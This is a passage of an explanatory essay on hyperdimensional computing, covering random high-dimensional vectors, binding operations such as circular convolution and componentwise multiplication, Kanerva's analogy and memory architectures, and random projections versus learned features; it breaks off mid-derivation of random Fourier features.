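# Hyperdimensional computing and random projections: what random high-dimensional vectors can do, and how binding relates to learned representations

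## High-dimensional vectors and the two questions asked of them

Hyperdimensional computing works with very long vectors, which are lists of numbers, usually thousands of them. Every item, whether a letter, a colour or a whole record about a person, has its own vector, and in the simplest systems the starting vectors are random. A few fixed arithmetic operations combine vectors into new ones of the same length, and the same operations take the combinations apart again. Researchers also call the field "vector symbolic architectures". Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I*, place it between two older schools of artificial intelligence: the symbolic school, which manipulates explicit symbols by rules, and the connectionist school, which passes signals through networks of simple units loosely modelled on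 neurons. Two of the field's founders, Tony Plate and Pentti Kanerva, worked out the algebra independently in the 1990s.

Large neural networks also represent things as long lists of numbers, but they learn those numbers from data. We don't yet know how closely the learned lists resemble random ones, or whether random lists can do the same work. Both questions require a little geometry.

### Comparing vectors

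A vector is an ordered list of numbers, and its dimension is how many numbers it contains. Three numbers can specify a point in a room, and ten thousand specify a point in a space that nobody can picture, though the arithmetic is the same. We use a vector as a representation when we choose it to stand for something, such as *circle*.

One could instead give *circle* a single dedicated unit that switches on when a circle appears. Quanta Magazine's *A New Approach to Computation Reimagines Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a network that must tell circles from squares and red from blue. With dedicated units it needs four outputs, one for each combination, and every further attribute multiplies that number. The neuroscientist Bruno Olshausen objects that a brain that worked this way would need a unit just for detecting purple Volkswagens. In a distributed representation, the whole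 list of numbers represents the thing, and no single number has a meaning of its own. A hypervector is a distributed representation with thousands of components, often random ones. The minimum length is loosely defined, and *Cross-Layer Design of Vector-Symbolic Computing* (2025) puts it at about 1,000.

Since single components mean nothing, we have to compare whole vectors. The basic tool is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching components. Dividing it by the lengths of both vectors gives the cosine, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are orthogonal (at right angles) and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For vectors of 0s and 1s, it is simpler to count the places where they differ. This count is the Hamming distance, often given as a fraction *d* of the dimension. If every 0 is replaced by −1, the cosine equals 1 − 2*d*, so the two measures carry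 the same information, and vectors that differ in exactly half their places have a cosine of 0.

### Random vectors are almost always unrelated

Two random strings of 10,000 bits are equally likely to agree or disagree at each position, so the number of disagreements behaves like the number of heads in 10,000 coin tosses, with a mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of 50. *Hyperdimensional Computing* (Kanerva, 2009), the tutorial that gave the field its current name, works out what this implies for the whole space. Less than a millionth of all other points lie within 4,760 bits of any given point, and less than a billionth lie within 4,700. The same fractions lie beyond 5,240 and 5,300 bits. Nearly the entire space therefore sits in a band 600 bits wide, halfway between the point and its opposite.

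The value 0.476 corresponds to a cosine of 0.048. Two random hypervectors are therefore nearly orthogonal, meaning their cosine is close to zero, and even a cosine of 0.05 would be extremely rare. *Vector Symbolic Finite State Machines in Attractor Neural Networks* (2022) explains that this happens for vectors of +1s and −1s because the similarity of two independent vectors is the average of a random series of +1s and −1s, which tends towards zero as the series gets longer.

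Random vectors are less likely to resemble each other by chance when they have more components. *Hardware Optimizations of Dense Binary Hyperdimensional Computing* (2018) gives the standard deviation of the distance between random binary vectors, as a fraction of the dimension *D*, as 1/(2√*D*). With 100 components, about one random pair in twenty has a cosine above 0.2 or below −0.2, which is enough to cause regular confusion. With 10,000 components, a cosine of 0.2 is twenty standard deviations out and practically never occurs.

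A space of *D* dimensions has at most *D* directions that are all at right angles to one another, but if the angles can be slightly off, the number of directions grows exponentially with *D*, as Kleyko and colleagues note. Most of the field relies on this property. By a standard bound on sums of random signs, one could draw ten billion random vectors of 10,000 components and still expect every pair to have a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1. Doubling the dimension roughly squares the number one can draw. So a system that needs a vector for a new item can draw one at random, without checking it against the vectors already in use.

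The same geometry makes hypervectors tolerant of bit errors. If a third of the bits of a 10,000-bit vector A are flipped, the result is about 3,333 bits from A, while unrelated vectors are still about 5,000 bits away. Kanerva considers a harder case where a second meaningful vector, B, is unusually close to A, only 2,500 bits away. After noise flips a random third of A's bits, the result is on average 3,333 bits from A and 4,166 from B. That gap is 17 standard deviations, so mistaking A for B is possible in principle but will not happen in practice.

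### Putting vectors together and taking them apart

Bundling means adding vectors. The sum resembles each of its members (for three random vectors, the cosine with each is about 0.58), so it can represent a set. But bundling alone does not record which items belonged together. The vectors for *red*, *circle*, *blue* and *square* have the same sum whether the scene held a red circle and a blue square or a blue circle and a red square. Connectionists called this problem the superposition catastrophe, and it was one of the main reasons for developing the field.

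Binding solves this problem by combining two vectors into one that represents their pairing. In hyperdimensional computing, the result resembles neither input. When the components are +1 and −1, two vectors can be bound by multiplying them component by component. For example, if the vector for *capital* is (+1, −1, −1, +1) and the vector for *Paris* is (−1, −1, +1, +1), their product is (−1, +1, −1, +1), which is orthogonal to both. Unbinding uses one member of the pair to recover the other. Here it is the same operation as binding. Multiplying the product by *capital* gives (−1, −1, +1, +1), which is *Paris*. In this pair, *capital* is the role, or variable, and *Paris* is the filler, or value.

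Real vectors are far longer than four components, and real records hold several pairs. A small record for France might be

*capital* × *Paris* + *currency* × *euro*

Multiplying the whole record by *capital* turns the first term into exactly *Paris* and the second into a product that resembles none of the known vectors and acts as random noise. Noise from the other items in the same vector is called crosstalk. The result has a cosine of about 0.71 with *Paris* and close to zero with every other vector in the system, so *Paris* can be recovered with a clean-up memory, which stores all the known vectors and returns the one closest to the noisy query. Crosstalk gets worse as more pairs are added, which limits how much one vector can hold.

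The arithmetic involves no training, and it is still in use. *Vector Field Transforms* (2026), a paper on memory for events in space and time, starts from the same sum of products but replaces the role with an object's identity and the filler with a position or a time. Other versions of hyperdimensional computing bind with other operations, and some also shuffle the components to keep track of order.

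### What training changes

An artificial neural network multiplies its input by large tables of numbers, called weights, with simple nonlinear steps in between. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs fit the data. A language model is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. According to the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens of text.

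A learned representation is the vector that a trained network computes for an input. Embeddings, for example, are learned vectors, one for each token. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar embeddings, so *happy* lies near *glad*. With randomly generated codes, *happy* is about as far from *glad* as it is from *salt*. Kanerva (2025), in *Autonomous Learning with High-Dimensional Computing Architecture Similar to von Neumann's*, regards this as a difference in kind, because his system explicitly calculates new representations from old ones, whereas a deep network's representations emerge in its layers during training.

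Most large language models today are transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector for each position in the text. This vector starts as the embedding of the token at that position, and each layer adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes one vector from the current position and one from each position up to and including it, scores the matches by dot product, and copies information mainly from the positions with the highest scores. The remaining layers, made of ordinary artificial neurons, work on each position separately.

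A single layer of neurons typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues estimate that, halfway through a 50-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons have fed into the stream as it has dimensions. Many researchers think that trained networks store more features than they have dimensions by placing them along nearly orthogonal directions, which they call superposition. People in hyperdimensional computing often use the same word for bundling. Because the stream is also a running sum, much like a bundle, someone might suspect that the two fields have found the same thing.

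### Three things that "unlearned" can mean

The word "random" covers several quite different set-ups in this debate.

The codes for symbols can be random. Kanerva describes a program that recognises which of 21 European languages a sentence is written in. It starts from 27 random vectors, one for each letter of the alphabet and one for the space, and computes everything else from them by arithmetic. The vector for *e* contains no information about the letter. Random codes work for symbols that have no natural likeness to one another, but they suit quantities badly, because unrelated codes for 20 and 21 don't record that the numbers are close. Kleyko and colleagues acknowledge that on many problems fully random codes lead to no useful behaviour. Practitioners then use encodings that give similar values similar vectors, as *Vector Symbolic Architectures as a Computing Framework for Emerging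 Hardware* (2021) describes.

A random projection instead starts with data that already have some structure, such as the strengths of the different frequencies in a recording of speech, and multiplies them by an untrained matrix of random numbers. Similar recordings produce similar vectors, and with enough output dimensions the projection nearly preserves the distances between recordings. Huang and colleagues used this method to identify speakers.

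A network can also use a random projection followed by a fixed nonlinear step, such as setting all negative numbers to zero. The outputs are called random features. Training changes only the final layer, a linear readout that computes a weighted sum of the features. Because the inner weights never change, the readout relies on a measure of similarity between inputs, called a kernel, that was fixed before any data arrived. The long-term memory in Kanerva's architecture has the same general structure, with a fixed layer that selects storage locations and an adjustable layer that holds the contents. *Density Encoding Enables Resource-Efficient Randomly Connected Neural Networks* (2019) makes the link to hyperdimensional computing explicit by using binding and bundling within a randomly connected network.

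Evidence about one of these set-ups does not carry over to the others. The fact that a random matrix preserves the distances between recordings is not evidence for or against using random codes for words in a language model. An "unlearned" system can still use data. The language program's starting vectors contain no information about the languages, but the program adds up its codes for three-letter sequences over about a million bytes of text per language, and those totals contain a lot of it.

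### The two questions and the three views

The first question is whether random representations are useful without training. The second is whether trained networks learn to use the operations of hyperdimensional computing, especially binding, or associate things in some other way.

The literature contains three views. The first is that random vectors are enough to compute with. High dimension provides a very large number of distinct codes, simple arithmetic combines them into structures, and training is needed, if at all, only to turn inputs such as images and sounds into vectors. The second is that useful features have to be learned, because a code chosen without regard to the data cannot pick out what matters in it. The third is that training produces the same algebra of bundling and binding inside networks, without anyone designing it in. This third view is compatible with either of the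 first two, though some of their supporters would draw opposite conclusions from it.

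## The case for computing with random vectors

Kanerva's 2009 tutorial builds on the observation that no two brains have the same wiring, yet two people can learn the same language. If brains with different circuits and internal codes can do the same computing, then it can't matter much which pattern of activity stands for *girl* in one person's brain, and what matters is how the patterns relate to one another. Within one brain, the pattern for *girl* should be closer to the pattern for *boy* than to the one for *locomotive*. But the patterns for *girl* in two brains need not have anything in common, just as two languages can express the same thought in unrelated words.

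A designer who accepts this can pick the starting codes arbitrarily, and drawing them at random assumes the least. Kanerva notes that a system that works in spite of randomness doesn't necessarily need it, and that near the senses and the muscles a neuron's position does carry information. The argument therefore covers only the more abstract levels, where signals from several senses have been combined. Even there, it shows only that arbitrary codes would be enough for a brain, not that brains use them.

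If the codes are arbitrary, the operations have to do the work. Bundling can't record which items belong together, so Kanerva asks for a kind of multiplication that takes two vectors and returns a third of the same length. He wants four things from it:

- It should be invertible, so that no information is lost and either member of a pair can be recovered with the other.
- It should distribute over addition, so that A × (B + C) = A × B + A × C. One multiplication then acts on every pair in a record at once.
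- It should preserve distance. Two fillers that resemble each other still do so, to the same degree, after binding to the same role.
- As a rule, the product should be unlike the vectors that went into it.

Several operations meet these conditions, some of them only approximately.

### Four ways to bind

*Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems* (Smolensky, 1987) uses the most direct binding operation, the tensor product. It multiplies every component of a role vector *a* by every component of a filler vector *b*. If both vectors have *n* components, the products form an *n* × *n* matrix whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is aᵢbⱼ. Multiplying this matrix by *a* and dividing by the squared length of *a* recovers *b* exactly. The binding also preserves similarity, since the dot product of two such matrices is the dot product of their roles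 times the dot product of their fillers. Order matters, because swapping *a* and *b* flips the matrix about its diagonal.

Binding two 1,000-component vectors by their outer product gives a matrix of a million numbers, and binding that matrix to another role vector gives a billion. The bound pair is also in a different space from its members, so it can't simply replace a filler in a larger structure. Geoffrey Hinton had proposed that a network should be able to compress a whole into a vector no longer than those for its parts, then use that vector as part of a larger whole, but he didn't suggest a concrete method. *Holographic Reduced Representations* (Plate, 1995) provided one.

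Plate's operation is circular convolution. It adds up the entries of Smolensky's matrix along its diagonals, wrapping around at the edges, which leaves *n* numbers:

cⱼ = Σₖ aₖ bⱼ₋ₖ (with indices that wrap around at *n*)

With three components this gives

c₀ = a₀b₀ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁
c₁ = a₀b₁ + a₁b₀ + a₂b₂
c₂ = a₀b₂ + a₁b₁ + a₂b₀

It is not obvious that anyone could get *b* back out of this. Plate unbinds with a closely related operation, circular correlation, whose first output is a₀c₀ + a₁c₁ + a₂c₂. Substituting the three lines above and collecting terms gives

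b₀(a₀² + a₁² + a₂²) + b₁(a₀a₂ + a₁a₀ + a₂a₁) + b₂(a₀a₁ + a₁a₂ + a₂a₀)

If the components of *a* are random, with mean zero and variance 1/*n*, the first bracket is close to 1. The other brackets are sums of products with random signs, so they are close to 0. But a long vector has many of these brackets, and together they produce about as much noise as signal. Even with a single pair, the recovered vector therefore has a cosine of only about 0.7 with the original filler, and a clean-up memory is needed to identify that filler.

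Circular convolution is easier to understand through the Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a set of waves, each with a magnitude and an angle. Convolving two vectors multiplies the magnitudes of matching waves and adds their angles. Undoing this exactly means subtracting one vector's angles and dividing by its magnitudes. Plate's approximate inverse subtracts the angles but leaves the magnitudes alone. This works better for ordinary random vectors, because dividing by a tiny magnitude amplifies any noise. If every magnitude is exactly 1, as in the vectors Plate calls unitary, the two inverses are the same and unbinding a single pair is exact. Convolving *a* with *b* gives the same result as convolving *b* with *a*, and similar pairs give similar results. The fast Fourier transform computes the convolution in roughly *n* log *n* steps instead of *n*².

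Ross Gayler kept only the diagonal of Smolensky's matrix, which gives the componentwise multiplication used in the France example. For vectors of 0s and 1s, the equivalent is XOR, which writes a 0 where two bits agree and a 1 where they differ. For random vectors of +1s and −1s, componentwise multiplication meets all four of Kanerva's conditions exactly, apart from rare chance exceptions. It preserves distance because the role cancels: (A × X) × (A × Y) = X × Y. It is also the same as Plate's operation in Fourier form when the angles can only be 0 or 180 degrees, because adding those angles is the same as multiplying signs, as Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel (2020) point out in *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures*.

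Kanerva says that XOR can "overperform", and two of its properties can cause trouble. It ignores order, and it is its own inverse, so binding any vector to itself gives all zeros. His remedy is the fourth operation, permutation, which shuffles a vector's components in a fixed way. Shuffling A before binding it to B gives a different result from shuffling B before binding it to A. One can still recover either vector exactly, but the steps for A and B now differ.

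Permutation is also useful on its own. It is invertible, preserves all distances and distributes over both addition and multiplication, and its output normally looks unrelated to its input. Two random shuffles of 10,000 components agree, on average, in only one position. If P is a shuffle, the sequence *a, b, c* can be stored as PPA + PB + C, with each item shuffled once for every item that came after it. A shuffle can also serve as a role, so that a record is a sum of differently shuffled fillers. Kanerva notes that nobody has a practical way to compute, from the record and a filler, which shuffle was applied to that filler. When roles are vectors instead, multiplying the record by the filler finds the role.

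These are only the main designs. Schlegel and colleagues compare eleven systems, including some that turn one vector into a matrix and multiply the other by it. In those, the order of the vectors matters and the number of steps rises to about *n*².

Plate tested the design on sentences, with vectors of 512 components. He represented "Mark ate the fish" as *eat* + *eater* × *Mark* + *eaten* × *fish*, with × for convolution. The vector for *Mark* was the sum of random vectors for *being* and *person* and one unique to him. Querying the sentence for the eater returned a vector whose dot product was 0.62 with *Mark*, 0.47 with *John* and 0.41 with *Paul*. John and Paul scored well because they are people too. A system could also compare whole sentences by who did what to whom, without decoding them. "John saw the fish" and "The fish saw John" contain the same items, but their vectors had a dot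 product of only 0.33, compared with 0.71 for "John saw the fish" and "John saw Mark".

A sentence vector has the same length as a word vector, so it can also be a filler. Plate nested "Mark ate the fish" inside "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish". Decoding both levels without cleaning up in between to find the eater gave *Mark* a score of 0.27 and *Paul* 0.23, which is uncomfortably close. Cleaning up the inner sentence before decoding it restored the wider margin. Plate compared his method with a network by Jordan Pollack that learned to compress structures into fixed-length vectors. He writes that the network learned slowly and handled new items and structures very unevenly. A fixed operation works the same way on new symbols as on old ones, which is probably the strongest practical argument for computing with random vectors.

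Plate's operation, convolution, ignores the order of its inputs, so when one sentence is nested inside another with the same verb, the agent of the object and the object of the agent get the same code. He suggests shuffling each input in a different way to avoid this.

### What is the dollar of Mexico?

In *Dual Role of Analogy in the Design of a Cognitive Computer*, Kanerva (1998) argued that language is thoroughly metaphorical and that people explain unfamiliar things in terms of familiar ones. Someone who calls the peso "the Mexican dollar," for example, expects to be understood. The question "What is the dollar of Mexico?" has become the field's standard demonstration and gave Kanerva's *What We Mean When We Say "What's the Dollar of Mexico?"* (2010) its title.

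Start with a random vector of +1s and −1s for each of three roles and six fillers, and bind by componentwise multiplication. The two records are

*U* = *name* × *USA* + *capital* × *Washington* + *currency* × *dollar*

*M* = *name* × *Mexico* + *capital* × *Mexico City* + *currency* × *peso*

Multiply one record by the other. Because multiplication distributes over addition, the result has nine terms, one for each way of taking a pair from *U* and a pair from *M*. In three of them the roles match. The last pairs, for example, give *currency* × *dollar* × *currency* × *peso*, and since *currency* × *currency* is a vector of 1s, the role drops out. So

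*F* = *U* × *M* = *USA* × *Mexico* + *Washington* × *Mexico City* + *dollar* × *peso* + six other terms

The other six have roles that do not match, such as *name* × *USA* × *capital* × *Mexico City*. Nothing cancels in them, and they resemble no vector the system knows. Now multiply *F* by *dollar*:

*dollar* × *F* = *peso* + eight other terms

The third term has become exactly *peso*, because *dollar* × *dollar* is again all 1s. The first two have become noise, such as *dollar* × *USA* × *Mexico*. The other six were already noise. Two of them contain *dollar*, which cancels, but the remaining products, such as *currency* × *name* × *Mexico*, still stand for nothing. Because all nine terms have the same length and are nearly at right angles to each other, the result has a cosine of about 1/3 with *peso*. Chance similarities between vectors with 10,000 components are far smaller, so the clean-up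 memory will return *peso*.

The calculation works without looking up what kind of thing a dollar is. The vector *F* can also be used to answer other questions of this kind. For example, multiplying it by *Washington* gives *Mexico City*. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part II* (2021) says that this has no direct counterpart in conventional symbol processing, which would search through the records one step at a time. It also says that learned word vectors can solve such analogies by addition and subtraction.

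*F* works in both directions because the binding is its own inverse, so *peso* × *F* gives *dollar*. This is harmless for currencies, but it is a defect for a rule that should only run one way, and the survey lists it as one. Schlegel and colleagues conclude that with bindings that are not their own inverse, one has to keep both records, find the dollar's role in the American one, and then look up that role in the Mexican one. That seems too strict, because *Variable Binding for Sparse Distributed Representations* (2020) binds the Mexican record to the *inverse* of the American one, which again gives a single vector that turns *dollar* into *peso*. That vector works only in this direction, and turning *peso* back into *dollar* requires its inverse.

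Kanerva also shows that the roles are dispensable. The Mexican record can use the American one as its template:

*USA* × *Mexico* + *dollar* × *peso*

Here *dollar* stands for *currency*. Kanerva thinks children start out reasoning this way, knowing Mom and Dad as particular people and understanding everybody else's parents by comparison with them. The algebra doesn't distinguish variables from values, which he considers an advantage in a model of thinking.

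### Where the mapping breaks

The trick depends on the two records having different fillers. Kanerva's tutorial describes the case where two records have the same fillers in two roles and different ones in the third, as records for France and Germany could.

*France* = *continent* × *Europe* + *currency* × *euro* + *capital* × *Paris*

*Germany* = *continent* × *Europe* + *currency* × *euro* + *capital* × *Berlin*

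Turning the first record into the second takes only one substitution, and the vector for it is *Paris* × *Berlin*. Multiplying the French record by this vector correctly turns *capital* × *Paris* into *capital* × *Berlin*. But it also multiplies the continent and currency pairs by *Paris* × *Berlin*, and nothing in them cancels it, so these pairs, which already matched the German record, become noise. The French record's cosine with the German one falls from about 2/3 to about 1/3.

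Multiplying the full records together, as in the Mexican example, fails in a different way. *Europe* × *Europe* and *euro* × *euro* both equal a vector of 1s, and multiplying by 1s changes nothing. Asking "What is the Paris of Germany?" therefore gives two copies of *Paris* and one of *Berlin*, so the clean-up memory returns *Paris*. The two-step method avoids this if the clean-up happens between the steps. *Paris* times the French record cleans up to *capital*, and *capital* times the German record gives *Berlin*.

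Kanerva meets the same problem when he tries to encode rules. His example is a rule about grandmothers. Its premises are that *x* is *y*'s mother and *y* is *z*'s father, and its conclusion is that *x* is *z*'s grandmother. Each relation has two role vectors, one for each person in it, and is encoded as the sum of the two role vectors after each is bound to its person. The rule is the vector for the conclusion multiplied by the sum of the vectors for the two premises. Multiplying the rule by the facts that Anna is the mother of Bill and Bill is the father of Cid gives 32 terms. Two of them are the pairs that encode Anna as the grandmother and Cid as the grandchild, and the rest are noise. Those two terms are enough to make the result resemble "Anna is the grandmother of Cid" more than any other relation between the three people.

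Because *x*, *y* and *z* are random vectors just as Anna, Bill and Cid are, the rule has the same form as an example of itself. One can therefore compute the rule from a single known family, and adding the vectors from several families improves it somewhat. Kanerva then tries "a brother of my brother is my brother". The same relation is on both sides of this rule, so the rule contains the vector of 1s, which copies the premises into the answer. The system's answer is that *b* is the brother of *c*, which was already a premise. Kanerva comments that such failures can at least be analysed, because every step is arithmetic that one can write out. This is true, and it's a real difference from a trained network, but somebody has to do the analysis for each kind of rule.

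### Vectors that gain meaning

So far the fillers have had no meaning beyond the records that contain them. Random indexing, which Kanerva and two colleagues introduced in 2000, gives each word a vector that reflects how people use the word.

It relies on the idea that words with related meanings occur in the same texts. One could count how often each word occurs in each document and use the row of counts as the word's vector. With 100,000 words and 200,000 documents, the table of counts has 200,000 columns, and every new document adds another. Latent semantic analysis, an older method, compresses the table to a few hundred columns using singular-value decomposition. This takes a lot of computation for a table of this size, and updating the result as documents arrive soon becomes impractical.

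Random indexing builds a table with a row for each word and a fixed number of columns, such as 10,000, so new documents don't add columns. Each document is assigned a random vector with twenty 1s and zeros everywhere else. A word's row is the sum of the vectors of the documents it appears in, with a document's vector added once for each occurrence. Two documents rarely have a 1 in the same column, since the expected overlap is 20 × 20 / 10,000, or 0.04 columns. Words that appear in many of the same documents, such as *sugar* and *salt*, therefore end up with similar rows because their sums include many of the same vectors. A variant gives each document ten 1s and ten −1s, which makes the components average out to zero, and Kanerva reports that it comes close to the quality of latent semantic analysis.

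As with the language program, the method starts from random labels, but drawing different ones would change the numbers and leave nearly the same neighbours. Kanerva classes the method as a special case of random projection, since it amounts to multiplying the full table of counts by a random matrix without writing out the table.

He also acknowledges that such vectors contain little information. They are built only by addition, so a word's vector describes an unordered bag of contexts. This might be enough to identify what a story is about, but not what happens in it. By 2008 other researchers had begun to add word order, using convolution or permutation.

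### A classifier made of sums

The most common practical use of the operations is a classifier with one vector for each class. Kanerva's language program is a standard example that uses all three operations.

To encode the three-letter sequence *the*, the program shuffles the vector for *t* twice and the vector for *h* once, leaves the vector for *e* alone, and multiplies the three together. Without the shuffling, *the* and *eth* would have the same vector, and in *eel* the two *e*s would cancel and leave only the vector for *l*. A language's profile, or prototype, is the sum of the vectors for all the three-letter sequences in its training text. The program computes a vector for a new sentence the same way and picks the language whose profile has the highest cosine with it.

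This scheme learns by adding vectors, with no error signal and only one pass over the data. Including another language requires one more vector and leaves the others unchanged. Kanerva (2025) reports that training and testing together took less than eight minutes on a laptop, and that the few mistakes were mostly between related languages.

One can also query the profile for the letter that most often follows *th*. Multiplying the English profile by the twice-shuffled *t* and the once-shuffled *h* reduces every sequence that began with *th* to its last letter and leaves the others as noise. The result resembles each letter in proportion to how often it followed *th*, and the closest letter is *e*. In effect, the profile is a table of 27³ = 19,683 counts randomly compressed into 10,000 components.

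The classifier uses only the frequencies of three-letter sequences, which its designers chose because they expected them to tell languages apart. The vectors could have stored less useful features just as easily, so the method's success on a task depends heavily on the encoding a person chooses.

### A memory, and a computer around it

One vector can hold only a few items before crosstalk makes them hard to recover, so a system that learns for years needs a memory for storing many vectors. In 1988 Kanerva proposed sparse distributed memory, in which each location has a fixed address that is a long vector instead of a number. Only a tiny fraction of the possible addresses have a physical location. A query activates the locations whose addresses are similar enough to it, which are a small share of the total. To store a vector, the memory adds it to the contents of every active location. To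 read, it combines the contents of the active locations, and the vector stored under that query stands out from the rest. A slightly wrong query still works because it activates mostly the same locations. If each vector is stored with itself as the address, the memory can recover the original from a noisy version by feeding its output back in for a few rounds. If each vector is stored with the previous one as the address, the memory can recall sequences. But if it has seen both *E* and *Z* follow *D*, it can't tell from *D* alone which should come next, so Kanerva uses shuffled sums of the last few items as the address.

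Kanerva's 2025 paper describes a machine based on this. Where an ordinary computer has a processor and a memory, his has a working memory, in which the three operations put vectors together and take them apart, and a sparse distributed memory for long-term storage. He assumes that the working memory can handle up to ten vectors at a time, which is about what the arithmetic allows, and he likes that this agrees with the psychologist George Miller's finding that people can keep about seven things in mind. A single vector called the focus summarises the current state. It receives input from the senses, produces actions, and is the address for every query to the long-term memory. The machine stores its history as a chain of these states. When it meets a state like an earlier one, the long-term memory returns what followed the earlier one as a prediction.

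Kanerva claims that the design is as powerful as an ordinary computer, in the sense used in the theory of computation. He also claims that it needs little backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, which works backwards from the output errors to adjust the weights, and that its memory gets gradually worse when overloaded, whereas a conventional network can suddenly forget everything. He finds that the wiring of the long-term memory closely resembles that of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that contains over half its neurons. With 50 billion small cells called granule cells acting as storage locations, a human could store one vector a minute for a hundred years.

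The evidence is weaker than the claims. The computing-power claim concerns what the operations can express, and it gives little indication of what the machine would learn from experience. The paper describes one experiment in detail, the language program. It reports no robot running on the architecture, and Kanerva leaves it to future research whether the architecture simulates thinking well. He also lists what is missing. It is unclear how to write programs in vectors, so for now conventional software on a conventional computer controls the system. The existing sparse distributed memory is inefficient. Neuroscience has a candidate for the long-term memory but none for the working memory.

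A hyperdimensional computer needs its inputs as long vectors, so sights and sounds must first be converted. Kanerva allows that this preprocessing could be engineered, inherited, or learned early on with backpropagation and then frozen. This matters for the dispute over learned features because computing with random vectors begins only after the preprocessing has determined which features of a scene to represent.

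This gives a fairly exact meaning to the claim that random vectors are useful in themselves. They are, in Kanerva's words, "the medium that makes certain kinds of computing possible". They supply an almost unlimited stock of distinct names and an algebra for building structures out of them, without any data. But they contain no information about the world. In the Mexican example, *currency* cancelled because whoever wrote the two records had recognised that dollars and pesos play the same part, and had used the same random vector for that role in both records. If the records had come from two databases that each drew their own vector for *currency*, the same arithmetic would have produced noise.

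## The case that useful features must be learned

Kanerva's country records contain roles that a person chose, but raw data come without any. A photograph is a list of pixel brightnesses, and you can't tell from any single brightness whether the photograph contains a face. A random projection, chosen without reference to the data or the task, turns the list into a hypervector. It preserves the geometry of the input well, including everything irrelevant to the task, in its original proportions. Supporters of learned features conclude that something else has to find the part that matters.

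### What a random projection preserves

The central result is the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, give it in an exact form. Take *N* points in a space of any dimension and choose a tolerance *e* between 0 and 1. If

*d* ≥ 4 ln *N* / (*e*²/2 − *e*³/3)

then some linear map into *d* dimensions changes the squared distance between every pair of points by at most a fraction *e*. For 10,000 points and a tolerance of 0.1, the numerator is 36.8 and the denominator 0.00467, so about 7,900 dimensions are enough. The original dimension doesn't appear in the formula, so the points could have a million coordinates each. The number of points matters only through its logarithm, and a million points would need about 11,800 dimensions.

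The proof projects the points onto a random *d*-dimensional subspace and rescales the result. For any one pair of points, the chance that this distorts their squared distance by more than *e* is at most 2/*N*². There are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so the chance that at least one fails is at most 1 − 1/*N*. All pairs therefore pass with probability at least 1/*N*, which proves that a good map exists. With 1.5 times as many dimensions, a single random projection succeeds with probability at least 1 − 1/*N*, or 99.99% in this example.

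Bandeira and colleagues stress that one can choose a random projection before seeing any data. Methods such as principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most, need the whole dataset first. Choosing in advance is an advantage when data arrive in a stream, but it means the projection can't favor the measurements that matter for a particular task. Suppose that each example consists of 1,000 equally variable measurements and only one of them determines the answer. That measurement contributes about a thousandth of the squared distance between two examples, which is a hundredth of the error that the lemma allows at a tolerance of 0.1. It therefore has little effect on a method that compares examples by distance, before or after the projection, whereas a learned projection could discard the other 999.

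Hyperdimensional systems often keep only the sign of each output, giving a code of +1s and −1s. *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing* (Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing, 2020) shows that this still preserves angles. Each component of the code comes from one random direction, and its sign depends on which side of the plane perpendicular to that direction the input is on. Two inputs get different signs only if the plane passes between them. The plane cuts the flat sheet containing both inputs and the origin along a line, which is equally likely to lie at any angle because the direction was random. If the inputs are θ degrees apart, the line falls between them with probability θ/180.

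Inputs 60 degrees apart should therefore differ in a third of their components. With 10,000 components that is 3,333, give or take 47. Inputs at right angles differ in half, just as unrelated random hypervectors do. The error depends on the number of random directions, not the size of the input, so the method is as accurate for a large image as for a small one.

### Why width alone is not enough

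The simplest way to classify examples is to compute a weighted sum of their features and check whether it exceeds a threshold. Two classes are linearly separable if some choice of weights and threshold classifies every example correctly. In a standard example of classes that are not linearly separable, one class contains the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) and the other contains (0, 1) and (1, 0). No straight line puts the two classes on opposite sides.

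Multiplying the four points by a random matrix with 10,000 rows does not let a linear readout separate them. Each of the 10,000 outputs is a weighted sum of the two inputs, so a weighted sum of those outputs is also a weighted sum of the two inputs. In symbols, *w* · (Φ*x*) = (Φᵀ*w*) · *x*. Every boundary that a linear readout can produce in the large space is therefore a straight line in the original one.

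A single nonlinear unit, called a rectified linear unit (ReLU), solves the problem. This artificial neuron returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Let *h* be the larger of 0 and *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1, so that *h* is 1 at the point (1, 1) and 0 at the other three. Then *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*h* equals 0 for the first class and 1 for the second.

Width helps once there is a nonlinear step. *Rethinking the Shape Convention of an MLP* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites Cover's 1965 theorem for the claim that data are more likely to be linearly separable in a space of sufficiently high dimension. Thomas Cover counted the ways a flat boundary can divide a set of points into two classes. If the points are in general position, meaning that they have no accidental alignments, and there are no more points than dimensions, a flat boundary can produce every possible division. With twice as many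 points as dimensions, it can produce exactly half of them. So 10,000 nonlinear random features will normally separate any two classes among 10,000 examples, even if the classes were assigned at random. Separating the training examples therefore doesn't show that the system has learned anything. How it classifies a new example depends on which training examples the features make it resemble.

### A similarity fixed in advance

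In 2007 Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht showed how to make random features for a kernel (a measure of similarity) that depends only on the difference between the inputs. The usual example is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−|*x* − *y*|²/2), which is 1 for identical inputs, 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3.

Their method, random Fourier features, draws a random vector *w* and a random angle *b* for each feature and computes √2 cos(*w* · *x* + *b*). For two inputs, the product of their features is

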